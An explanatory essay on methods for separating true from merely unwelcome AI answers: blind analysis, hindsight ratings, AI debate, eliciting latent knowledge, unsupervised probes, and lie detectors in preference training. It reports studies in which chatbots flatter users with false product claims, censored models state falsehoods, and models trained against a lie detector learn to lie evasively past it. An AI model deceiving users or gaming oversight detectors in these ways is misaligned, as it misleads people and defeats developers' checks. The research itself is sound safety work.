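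These corrections still require someone who knows more than the shortcut would tell them. If every founder sincerely disbelieves all bad news, they will rate every unwelcome answer "false", and those verdicts will earn nothing once the developer allows for the shortcut. The developer will learn that the verdicts contain no information, but not which answers are true.

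## Changing what raters see before they judge

A developer can change what raters see before they judge an answer, rather than how they are paid. Biechy and colleagues showed that an observer who changes the conditions of a choice can detect some biases that ordinary choices don't reveal. A developer could reverse whom an answer inconveniences, hide its conclusion, wait until its consequences are known, or have two models argue about it first.

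### Reversing who is inconvenienced

Anthropic uses a swap of this kind to test models for political bias. Its Paired Prompts method sends a model two requests on the same disputed topic from opposing political perspectives, such as the Democratic and Republican positions on healthcare, and another model grades the two answers. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics. The main score, even-handedness, depends on whether both answers are helpful and whether they match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and only bullet points for the other gets a low score.

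The six models tested, since replaced by newer ones, scored between 66% (Llama 4) and 97% (Gemini 2.5 Pro). Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did the grading, scored 94%. GPT-5 agreed with its even-handedness grades 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral without engaging with the request.

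The method compares the two answers with each other, so nobody has to decide which policy is better. A developer could test raters in the same way, which would approximate the stakes test. Suppose an earlier month's accounts show the same $900,000 in the bank but a loss of only $50,000, because the company received $50,000 listed as "licence fee". The model assumes that the fee will recur every month and answers "eighteen months". It makes the same assumption about the equipment payment and answers "nine months". If the founder accepts the assumption about the fee but rejects it about the equipment payment, she may be rejecting the second answer because it is inconvenient.

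She may also have a good reason to treat them differently. The founder whose partner told her the company bought the equipment has heard nothing similar about the fee, so the swap would wrongly make her look biased. The developer would have to choose items she has no other information about.

Even then, equal treatment is wrong if the facts differ between the two cases. Suppose 80% of licence fees recur but only 30% of equipment payments do. A rater who knows this should accept the assumption about fees and reject it about equipment, which makes her right 75% of the time on an equal mix of the two. If the developer penalizes unequal verdicts, her best option is to accept both, which makes her right 55% of the time.

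The same objection applies to the political test. When research strongly supports one side, a model can only offer equally strong evidence for both by exaggerating the weaker case or withholding some of the evidence for the stronger one. For example, an honest model should find better evidence for Grok's statement about right-wing political violence, which Musk rejected, than for its opposite.

Equal effort is a more reasonable demand when the user asks for a persuasive essay or a joke. Anthropic's test includes both, but it also includes requests for research that backs up a position. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude call for factual accuracy on every topic, and for multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The published description of the even-handedness score includes no exception for settled facts.

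### Hiding the conclusion

Raters could also judge an answer's reasoning before they see its conclusion. Physicists do something similar to keep their expectations from affecting their measurements. In 1932 Frank Dunnington was measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass, and he worried that a scientist could "unconsciously work toward a certain value" by looking for corrections that moved the result closer to it. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* describes his solution. He asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He couldn't calculate the ratio without the exact angle, so he had to finish the rest of his analysis before he could know the answer.

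Small biases can matter a lot in such work. Suppose a physicist starts with 2,500 events and applies ten filters, each of which should keep 90% of them. About 872 should remain. If she chooses filters that each keep 1% more events than they should, 963 remain. The excess is about three times the typical random variation, so it looks like a real signal.

Klein and Roodman also looked for signs of this bias in past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron. The results tended to be closer to the previously published average than to the modern value. A statistical measure of their scatter, which should be about 83 by chance, was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the modern values. Experiments that used the same techniques may have shared unnoticed faults, so this doesn't prove that expectations influenced the physicists.

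Stanford News (2015) reports that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of blind analysis to reduce research bias. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* describes a version for psychology that needs two people. A data manager disguises the data, and an analyst chooses an analysis plan before learning the outcome.

Some journals prevent a study's results from influencing whether they accept it. In a registered report, reviewers judge the research question and proposed methods before the researchers collect any data. If they approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow it. More than 300 journals now offer this format, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

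Registered reports seem to let more unwelcome results into print. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* cites a comparison in which 56% of the main results in 71 registered reports were negative, compared with 4% in 152 ordinary articles from the same outlets. Researchers may choose the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the gap. Lower quality probably doesn't explain it, because when 353 researchers compared registered reports with standard papers on 19 criteria, in a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, the standard papers didn't score higher on any.

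A developer could show the founder the model's method but hide the figure. The model counts the equipment payment as a monthly cost and divides the bank balance by the monthly loss. If she objects that the payment might not recur, she has identified a possible error that someone can check. If she approves of the method and then rejects "nine months", the conclusion must have prompted the rejection. Blinding can therefore reveal an objection to the model's reasoning, but it can't show whether a rater who rejects the conclusion dislikes it or finds it implausible.

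The founder can also guess where the method leads, since any extra monthly cost makes the money run out sooner. The developer could hide more by removing the company's name and mixing its accounts with those of other companies. If the founder doesn't recognise her own accounts, she has no reason to fear the answer, but she also can't use what she knows about the lease. Klein and Roodman doubt that any blind technique can work when people select data by inspecting cases one at a time, as raters normally do.

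A sound method can still give a false answer. If most companies lease such equipment, assuming that the payment recurs is reasonable, and the founder may approve the assumption. But if her own company bought the equipment, "nine months" is wrong, and she is right to reject it when she sees it. Klein and Roodman stress that blinding removes only the influence of the experimenter's expectations, not other sources of error.

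### Waiting for the consequences

A rater who judges an answer as soon as she reads it has to predict how things will turn out, and the answer itself influences her prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that ordinary training therefore rewards models for making people too optimistic. They propose having raters judge an answer after they have seen its consequences, or a simulation of them.

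Liang and colleagues tested this with a shopping chatbot. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, but customers had to ask about them. A customer who needed an 8K television, for example, asked which ones qualified and then decided whether to buy. They scored the benefit to the customer at −1 for a product that lacked the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product, depending on its price.

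A language model played the customers during training. When these simulated customers rated a chatbot built on Llama 2 immediately after the conversation, its average satisfaction score was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its average benefit was −0.71. When they learned how their purchase had turned out before rating the chatbot, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and benefit rose to 0.18. In one example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had 8K resolution.

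Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two chatbots built on the newer Llama 3.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

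People were about equally satisfied with both chatbots at first, even though one had served them much worse. A developer who saw only the first row would have no reason to prefer either.

In the experiment, Liang and colleagues could tell each buyer whether the purchase met her requirement because they had made up the products and knew their features. In training, a model simulated the outcomes. They argue that this helps even if the simulation contains mistakes, because the chatbot's answer doesn't affect the simulation, so the chatbot gains nothing by giving a false impression. In one test, a small model simulated outcomes for its own training, and the benefit still reached 0.12. But a chatbot trained this way can still learn the simulation's errors.

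For the founder, hindsight would mean asking her again after nine months. If she has changed nothing and the account is empty, "nine months" was right. Her new verdict then amounts to a real certainty test, showing whether she first rejected the answer because she disbelieved it or for another reason, such as finding it unwelcome. If plenty of money is left, the answer was wrong and she was right to reject it. The bank balance provides the ground truth needed to tell false answers from true ones she rejected.

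The developer has to wait long enough, however. Liang and colleagues assume that each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the rater sees only *N* steps ahead, her estimate of the difference in value between two answers can be wrong by at most

γ^(*N*+1) × (*r*max − *r*min) / (1 − γ)

Here *r*max and *r*min are the highest and lowest possible rewards at each step. With monthly steps, γ at 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 6.6 after three months and 0.7 after 24. A founder who judges after three months has money left in the bank, so "eighteen months" may still look like the better answer.

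A simulation would avoid the wait, but it would have to assume either a lease or a purchase. A developer who doesn't know which to assume could simulate both and weight the results by probability. Suppose again that cutting costs needlessly loses the company $200,000 and failing to cut them in time loses it $900,000. If the chance of a lease is 31%, acting on "nine months" costs $138,000 on average and acting on "eighteen months" costs $279,000. Raters who saw these simulated outcomes would prefer "nine months" because it is safer to act on, even though it is probably false.

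Showing raters real outcomes can mislead them too. If the founder believes the warning and cuts her costs, the money will last longer than nine months, and a true answer may look false. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot had wrongly told them that no television had 8K resolution, they would not have learned of the mistake.

### Letting two models argue first

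Debate gives raters more evidence before they decide. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. Two studies have since tested whether debate helps people who start with mistaken beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One true claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The researchers selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from the 650 who completed a survey. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

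Each judge first said whether a claim was true. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. Both copies could cite reliable and unreliable sources, which the judge couldn't read. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges then gave a final verdict. The analysis covered 448 sessions of each kind.

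| Judges' views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved accuracy by about 7 percentage points in both groups. Rahman and colleagues highlight a larger benefit for mainstream judges, 15.2 points compared with 4.7 for sceptics, but those figures are differences in final accuracy between debate and a single advisor. The gap is wide for mainstream judges mainly because the single advisor often misled them. These judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with one advisor and 8.6% of debates. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptics was not statistically significant.

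The comparison between the two formats is also uneven, because the debate judges were a selected group with more practice. All 68 people worked with the single advisor first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The gain from before to after each debate is better evidence, since it compares the same judges on the same claims.

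Even that gain doesn't show that debate overcomes a dislike of the truth, because the main results group people by their general views rather than by whether a particular true claim was unwelcome to them. Sceptics began almost as accurate as mainstream judges, which suggests the correct answers were not much harder for them to accept overall.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) studied 507 people, using ten scientific and technological topics on which people would have only weak opinions, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements about a topic, which showed whether their overall belief was correct. They then chose between two more specific claims, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Others questioned a single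 advisor instead of reading a debate, as in the earlier study. Nobody judged more than one claim, so practice couldn't affect the comparison.

| General belief at the start | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 61.7% → 70.2% | 60.4% → 58.3% |
| Mistaken | 20.0% → 44.4% | 37.5% → 34.4% |
| All | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate on their own, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. The overall gain was statistically significant, but neither group's gain was significant by itself. People who questioned a single advisor instead became no more accurate, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, a larger rise than after a debate. This matters for ordinary chatbots, which usually present one side of a question with nobody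 to challenge it.

Carro and colleagues also calculated how groups of three readers would have voted. When they gave more weight to the more confident readers, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the readers added nothing to the gain from the debate.

Developers often use models as raters, so it matters that AI judges benefited less from debate. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma 3, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a correct or mistaken belief about the topic. Debate then significantly improved the accuracy of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the paper's title is too sweeping. But when Claude Sonnet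 4 was told to hold a mistaken belief, its accuracy fell from 13.1% without debate to 8.1% with it. It was also told to change its mind if the debate gave it strong reasons, so this result may reflect how it handled conflicting instructions rather than how it weighed evidence.

Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, had found that AI judges imitating their human participants were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information a judge lacks, and less when it has to change an existing belief. Their own AI judges probably knew most of the facts already, and often went wrong because of the beliefs they had been told to hold.

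For the founder, one model would argue that the company leased the equipment, and the other would argue that the company bought it. If the first model can point to identical payments in earlier months, the founder whose partner misinformed her has a reason to change her verdict. If she changes it, the developer learns that she rejected "nine months" because she didn't believe it. If the models have only one month's accounts, neither can offer evidence about the lease, and the more persuasive one may win.

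A founder who dreads the news could react differently to the same debate, because one of the two models will argue for the answer she wants. Like the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment, she may find that side more convincing. If she still rejects "nine months" after the debate, she may be avoiding bad news, or she may have correctly judged that the case for a purchase was stronger. The developer can't tell which without knowing who owns the equipment.

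## Using what the model itself knows

A language model may have information that its raters lack. Here, a model "knows" something if its internal state carries the information and lets it make correct predictions. If a model has seen identical equipment payments in earlier months' accounts, its internal state may indicate a lease even after training has taught it to answer "eighteen months". A developer who could read that state could compare it with the founder's verdict. If the founder rejects "nine months" and the model also represents it as false, the answer is probably wrong. If the model represents it as true, she may be rejecting a truth because it is inconvenient or because she honestly doesn't believe it.

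The comparison would be valuable even if the model made some mistakes. Suppose founders reject 400 answers, half of them true, and the model's internal judgment is correct for 90% of the true answers and 90% of the false ones. It would classify 180 true answers and 20 false ones as true, so nine in ten of the rejected answers it classified as true would be true. The hard part is finding that judgment inside the model without ground truth to show which part of its internal state to look at.

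### A reporter that imitates its raters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, gave this problem its name and its standard example, an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI takes certain actions. Some actions might let a thief tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears safe. To predict the camera's picture correctly in those cases, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state.

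The developers then train a second part, the reporter, to read that state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on easy cases, where people are sure what happened, and they hope it will answer honestly in hard cases too. But two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions, and reports that instead.

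In the easy cases people are right, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers and have the same loss. When a thief has tampered with the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator says the diamond is safe. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about language models. Even if the training answers contain no mistakes, the AI has no reason to tell questioners the truth rather than what they already believe.

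When the training data contains mistaken answers, training favours the simulator. If people label 1,000 questions and get 50 wrong, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 950. Christiano and colleagues set human error aside for most of their report because the problem is hard enough without it. A developer who trains on founders' verdicts can't do that, because those errors are why the developer wants to know what the model knows.

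Later proposals would penalize the simulator directly. A person who sees the same picture gives the same answer whether or not a thief is behind it, so developers might reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. If a founder thinks there is a 31% chance of a lease, this reporter would say "leased" 31% of the time, and its answers would vary without carrying any information about what the predictor had worked out.

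The Center tests a training strategy by looking for any plausible case in which it fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that training could produce a simulator, but finding out how often it would requires experiments.

### Looking for consistent answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, a method for reading a model's knowledge without labels or the model's own answers. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

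For each yes-or-no question, a program writes one version ending in "Yes" and another ending in "No". It runs both through the language model and records the activations, the numbers that the model computes internally. It then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and does the same for "No", so that the final word itself no longer stands out. Finally, it fits a probe, a small formula that converts activations into a probability that the text is true:

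*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · φ(*x*) + *b*)

Here φ(*x*) stands for the adjusted activations, σ is the logistic function, and θ and *b* are the numbers that training adjusts. Writing *p*⁺ for the probability of the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ for that of the "No" version, the loss for each question is

[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The left-hand term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by assigning 0.5 to everything, so the right-hand term rewards confidence by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. With the right-hand term alone, the probe could rate both versions as false. The combined loss is 0.25 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, 1 for two zeros, and 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2.

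The loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true", because a probe that reverses every answer can have an equally low loss. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever reading better matched the correct answers, so the method got a little help from those answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten sets of questions. Leaving out one model that had trained on most of the test material, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. When a prompt full of wrong answers cut one model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, the probe's accuracy stayed above 80%. Truth was also easy to find, sometimes from a single pair of texts. They called truth a salient feature, meaning it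 stands out strongly in the model's internal representation. They said the method works only if a model can judge a statement and does so while reading it.

But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any feature that divides questions into two groups, not just truth, satisfies the loss perfectly. One such feature is whether "yes" is the answer that founders want to hear. A probe could give a probability of 1 to every welcome answer and 0 to every unwelcome one. For each question, the two probabilities would add up to 1 and the smaller would be 0, so the loss would be zero, as it would be for a probe that tracked the truth.

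The theorem shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues asked a 70-billion-parameter model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many probes learned to tell the two words apart perfectly. When the prompt instead said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, the probes predicted Alice's opinion.

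In a subtler version, Alice never gave her opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she always answered wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answer about companies while staying accurate on other topics. Other methods that don't use labels mostly gave the right answer.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that a developer could list every feature that behaves like a belief and pick out the model's own, because there are probably too many. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of those sets of beliefs is roughly as consistent as knowledge. Requiring features to obey more logical rules wouldn't help much, because a representation of what founders like to believe could obey those rules too. *Cluster-norm for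 Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the original method tacitly assumes knowledge is the most salient feature left once the difference between "Yes" and "No" is removed.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, looked for labels that a model finds coherent as a set. Their method, internal coherence maximization, gives each possible set of true and false labels the score

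α × Σ log P(label of one example, given all the other labelled examples) − (number of contradictions)

The sum is high if the model confidently predicts each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one concept the model understands. Labelling everything "true" would also make the labels easy to predict, so the score subtracts a point for each contradiction, such as calling two different solutions to the same problem correct. The weight α balances the sum against this penalty.

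Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and fixes any contradictions. If the score rises, it keeps the change. If the score falls by *d*, it keeps the change with probability e^(−*d*/*T*). *T* shrinks over time, so the program can recover from early mistakes but becomes less likely to accept changes that lower the score. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels.

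| Task | Model's own labels | Supplied labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% | 63.0% |
| Checking solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 77.0% | 78.1% | 67.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer (Alpaca) | 68.0% | 65.5% | 53.0% |

The supplied labels were correct answers in the first two tasks and one person's verdict per pair in the third, so the method did almost as well as training on ground truth and slightly better than training on human verdicts. It also did better than people at guessing whether a man or a woman had written a blog post. Five people were right about 60% of the time, while the model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time. A model that only imitated human judgment wouldn't have done so well.

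Some of these results are less relevant to inconvenient truths than they look. The correct choice in the Alpaca task was the majority verdict of four people, so accuracy there measures how well a method predicts approval. For the misconceptions test, *Judging by the Cover* (2026) found that six features of an answer's wording, such as its length and its use of negation and hedging, were enough to classify about 69% of the answers correctly. That is well short of 91%, but it means a method can gain some of its score without any knowledge of the facts.

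Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which their method should fail. They asked which of two poems was better, but secretly counted any poem that mentioned the sun as the winner. The method did no better than chance, because the model's concept of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

A rival concept that the model understands well is a greater danger, because the method could produce confident and coherent labels for the wrong thing. Suppose a model labels 1,000 claims about companies. If it labels them by whether they are true, it can predict each label from the others with a probability of 90%, so the total log probability is 1,000 × log 0.9, or −105. If it labels them by whether founders want to hear them, the probability is 95% and the total is −51. If both sets are free of contradictions, the method selects the second because its total is higher. The method finds the concept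 that the model can apply most predictably, which may not be truth.

### Political leaning in place of accuracy

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when a rival concept is present. Most of their experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had received no post-training. They compared several ways of getting it to classify statements:

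- **Bootstrapped prompting** shows the model examples that it has labelled itself, and repeats the process with the new labels. It stood in for internal coherence maximization, which is much more expensive and produces labels of similar accuracy.
- **Probes without labels** included contrast-consistent search and a simpler method that finds the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most.
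- **An easy-to-hard probe** learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, in the hope that it would also recognise truth on harder subjects.

One test used claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each claim had separate labels for accuracy and political leaning, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, as it should. But when the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct, every method except certain ensembles still matched political leaning better than accuracy.

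This is close to the founder's problem, because a claim's political leaning largely determines who will like it. Since leaning and accuracy were unrelated, a method that sorted the claims perfectly by leaning would be right about the facts only half the time. A developer who used it to check raters' verdicts would restore true claims that favoured one side and discard those that favoured the other. The small model's limited knowledge may explain part of the failure, because leaning is easier to recognise from wording than accuracy, which may depend on an obscure statistic.

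The mathematics test is easier to interpret because the same model had already classified the unaltered problems. Each problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to pick the correct one. The altered prompts added that a professor had given a particular answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When the researchers instead changed one solution's punctuation, most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy, and most stayed within 2 when the change was to its tense.

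Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it was the most salient of the three features. They didn't measure salience separately, so this remains a hypothesis, but it fits what Farquhar and colleagues found with Alice. It also means these methods can be misled by the same cue that makes chatbots sycophantic. A developer who looked inside the model for its honest view of the founder's accounts might find the founder's opinion instead, if she had mentioned it in the prompt.

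Another test used each method to identify sexually explicit online comments. Every method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as it matched the labels for sexually explicit content, or better.

### Easy labels and ensembles

The easy-to-hard probe was trained on ground-truth labels, but it still failed the political test. Its labels had the same weakness as the easy cases in the vault. Everyone agrees that 51 is larger than 14, so such examples can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what people would say.

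Canavan and colleagues hoped to do better by combining methods. They trained one probe on the number comparisons and the unlabelled target questions at the same time. The target questions were meant to bring out the concepts relevant to them, and the labelled comparisons were meant to rule out the irrelevant ones. Other versions combined 128 or 256 probes, either by taking a vote or by giving more weight to those that did well on the number comparisons.

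In the PolitiFact test, political leaning skewed every method except ensembles built from the main directions of variation in the activations. Across all the tests, ensembles sometimes did better than the other methods, but not reliably. Voting can't remove a bias that most of the probes share. The researchers also tried the remedy from the *Cluster-norm* paper on the mathematics problems with the professor, but it made no appreciable difference.

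They also found that the two kinds of probe trained without labels became much less accurate when all their training examples were correct solutions. That makes sense, because if every solution is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. Oddly, training only on incorrect solutions didn't cause the same drop, although the same argument applies. The drop would matter in practice because a developer whose model is usually right would have mostly correct examples, and wouldn't know the proportion without ground truth.

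The methods were also too confident about questions of value. Using a larger Llama model, the researchers mixed mathematics solutions with political claims, such as "the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty." A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in the middle. The researchers measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from the mathematics solutions. This share would be close to 100% for a good method and 50% for one that scored both kinds of statement the same way. No method reached 60%, even though some separated correct from incorrect solutions well. A developer could therefore mistake a model's political preference for knowledge of a fact.

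Canavan and colleagues tested a representative set of methods, leaving out those that retrain the whole model. They could see the failures only because they had the correct labels. A developer using these methods where nobody knows the answers would get confident labels whether or not the methods had worked, and would have no sign that the labels described political leaning if they did.

### Models trained to suppress inconvenient truths

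Censorship is a real case in which models have apparently learned some facts and then learned not to say them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from Chinese developers. When asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, these models often refuse to answer, change the subject or make false claims. But they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts.

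The researchers started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive subjects and kept those that one of the models, Qwen3-32B, answered least accurately. The final test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts for checking the answers. An uncensored American model supplied the facts, and a second model verified them. Because the researchers chose questions that produced falsehoods, the results don't show how often the models mislead people in general.

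Casademunt and colleagues had two censored Qwen models assess the accuracy of their own earlier answers, presented as if another model had written them. Both did nearly as well as an uncensored model judging the same answers. But the smaller one did surprisingly badly when asked whether its own last reply had been inaccurate, admitting errors more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones. The censorship training had harmed its ability to judge a claim less than its ability to report that judgment about itself.

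This is encouraging for developers, because a model trained to give a welcome falsehood may still be able to recognise it as false. The researchers also tried many ways of making the answers more truthful. The best raised the smaller model's share of facts stated correctly, over ten answers to each question, from 26% to 73%, although none of the added material concerned the censored subjects. No method removed all the falsehoods.

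In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) asked six models developed in China the same 90 questions and used probes to look for falsehoods in their activations. The probes had been trained on a large collection of labelled falsehoods about other subjects. In every model except the smallest, all four kinds of probe had an AUC of at least 98%, which means that each would score a randomly chosen false answer higher than a randomly chosen truthful one at least 98% of the time.

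Both studies made the task easier by leaving out answers that were hard to classify as true or false. A more serious concern is that false answers on these subjects tend to repeat the Chinese government's position, while truthful ones tend to depart from it. A detector could therefore separate them by recognising official language, without any representation of truth, just as the methods in the PolitiFact test separated left from right. This is less likely because the probes were trained on other kinds of falsehood. A stronger test would include accurate statements that the government welcomes and false accusations against it.

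### Lie detectors in training

A developer with a working detector might use it to improve the training data. But rewarding a model for passing the detector could teach it to lie in ways the detector misses. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) investigates when each of these happens.

The researchers built a dataset of 65,000 examples, each with background information, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the background is that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and a finance chief asks the app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened. The deceptive answer is that there have been no incidents. They trained a detector on a model's activations, using correct labels for 5% of the examples.

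They then simulated cheap raters who prefer deceptive answers unless the detector exposes them. When the detector flags an answer, an expensive rater who knows the truth reviews it. An undetected lie earns a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters then prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time and a detected lie 12% of the time, though the paper gives 5% for detected lies.

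If the detector catches a share *q* of lies, a model that lies indiscriminately earns an average of 2(1 − *q*) − *q*, or 2 − 3*q*. That is less than the reward of 1 for honesty whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model can learn which lies the detector misses. When the detector caught 57% of lies, indiscriminate lying would have earned 0.29, yet a model trained by reinforcement learning ended up lying in 93% of its answers, and almost all of those lies passed the detector.

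Cundy and Gleave identified three conditions that affect the outcome:

- **The detector's hit rate.** With reinforcement learning, models lied in more than 85% of answers once the detector caught less than about 70–75% of lies. When it caught 95%, only 8% of answers were lies.
- **Exploration.** Direct preference optimization uses a fixed set of pairs instead of the model's own attempts, so the model has less chance to discover what the detector misses. Models trained this way lied in fewer than 25% of answers at realistic hit rates.
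- **Closeness to the starting model.** The starting model was already fairly honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for moving away from that model reduced lying almost to zero. With a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies.

With the weakest penalty, every answer followed a template that began "[Responding with caution] Initial reports suggest", which the detector apparently failed to flag. In a less extreme case, the evasive answers still had higher detector scores than truthful ones, although most were below the alarm threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many of them but also caused more false alarms.

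Developers might settle for a weak detector to limit false alarms. In these experiments, the detector caught about 68% of lies when it wrongly flagged 0.1% of truthful answers, and about 91% when it wrongly flagged 1%. The safer 91% setting therefore sends ten times as many truthful answers to the expensive rater. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, fixed training pairs, a strong penalty for moving away from a trusted model, and a separate detector, kept out of training, that can reveal evasion.

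The experiments used one dataset, models with at most 8 billion parameters, and a fixed formula in place of human raters. Detectors may work better on larger models, but those models may also need fewer examples to learn what a detector misses. The study counted an answer as deceptive only if it contradicted the background information. If the founder's accounts show that the equipment is leased, "eighteen months" is a lie by this definition. If they list only "equipment", the answer may be an honest mistake, which a lie detector isn't meant to flag.

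### What the model never learned

Every method described here aims to recover what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that their probes "can only be as accurate as the model's own belief". The censored models could recognise their false answers because they had apparently learned the facts from text that the censors didn't control. If a developer had also removed those facts from the training text, the model might have believed the official account, and its internal state would have matched its false answers.

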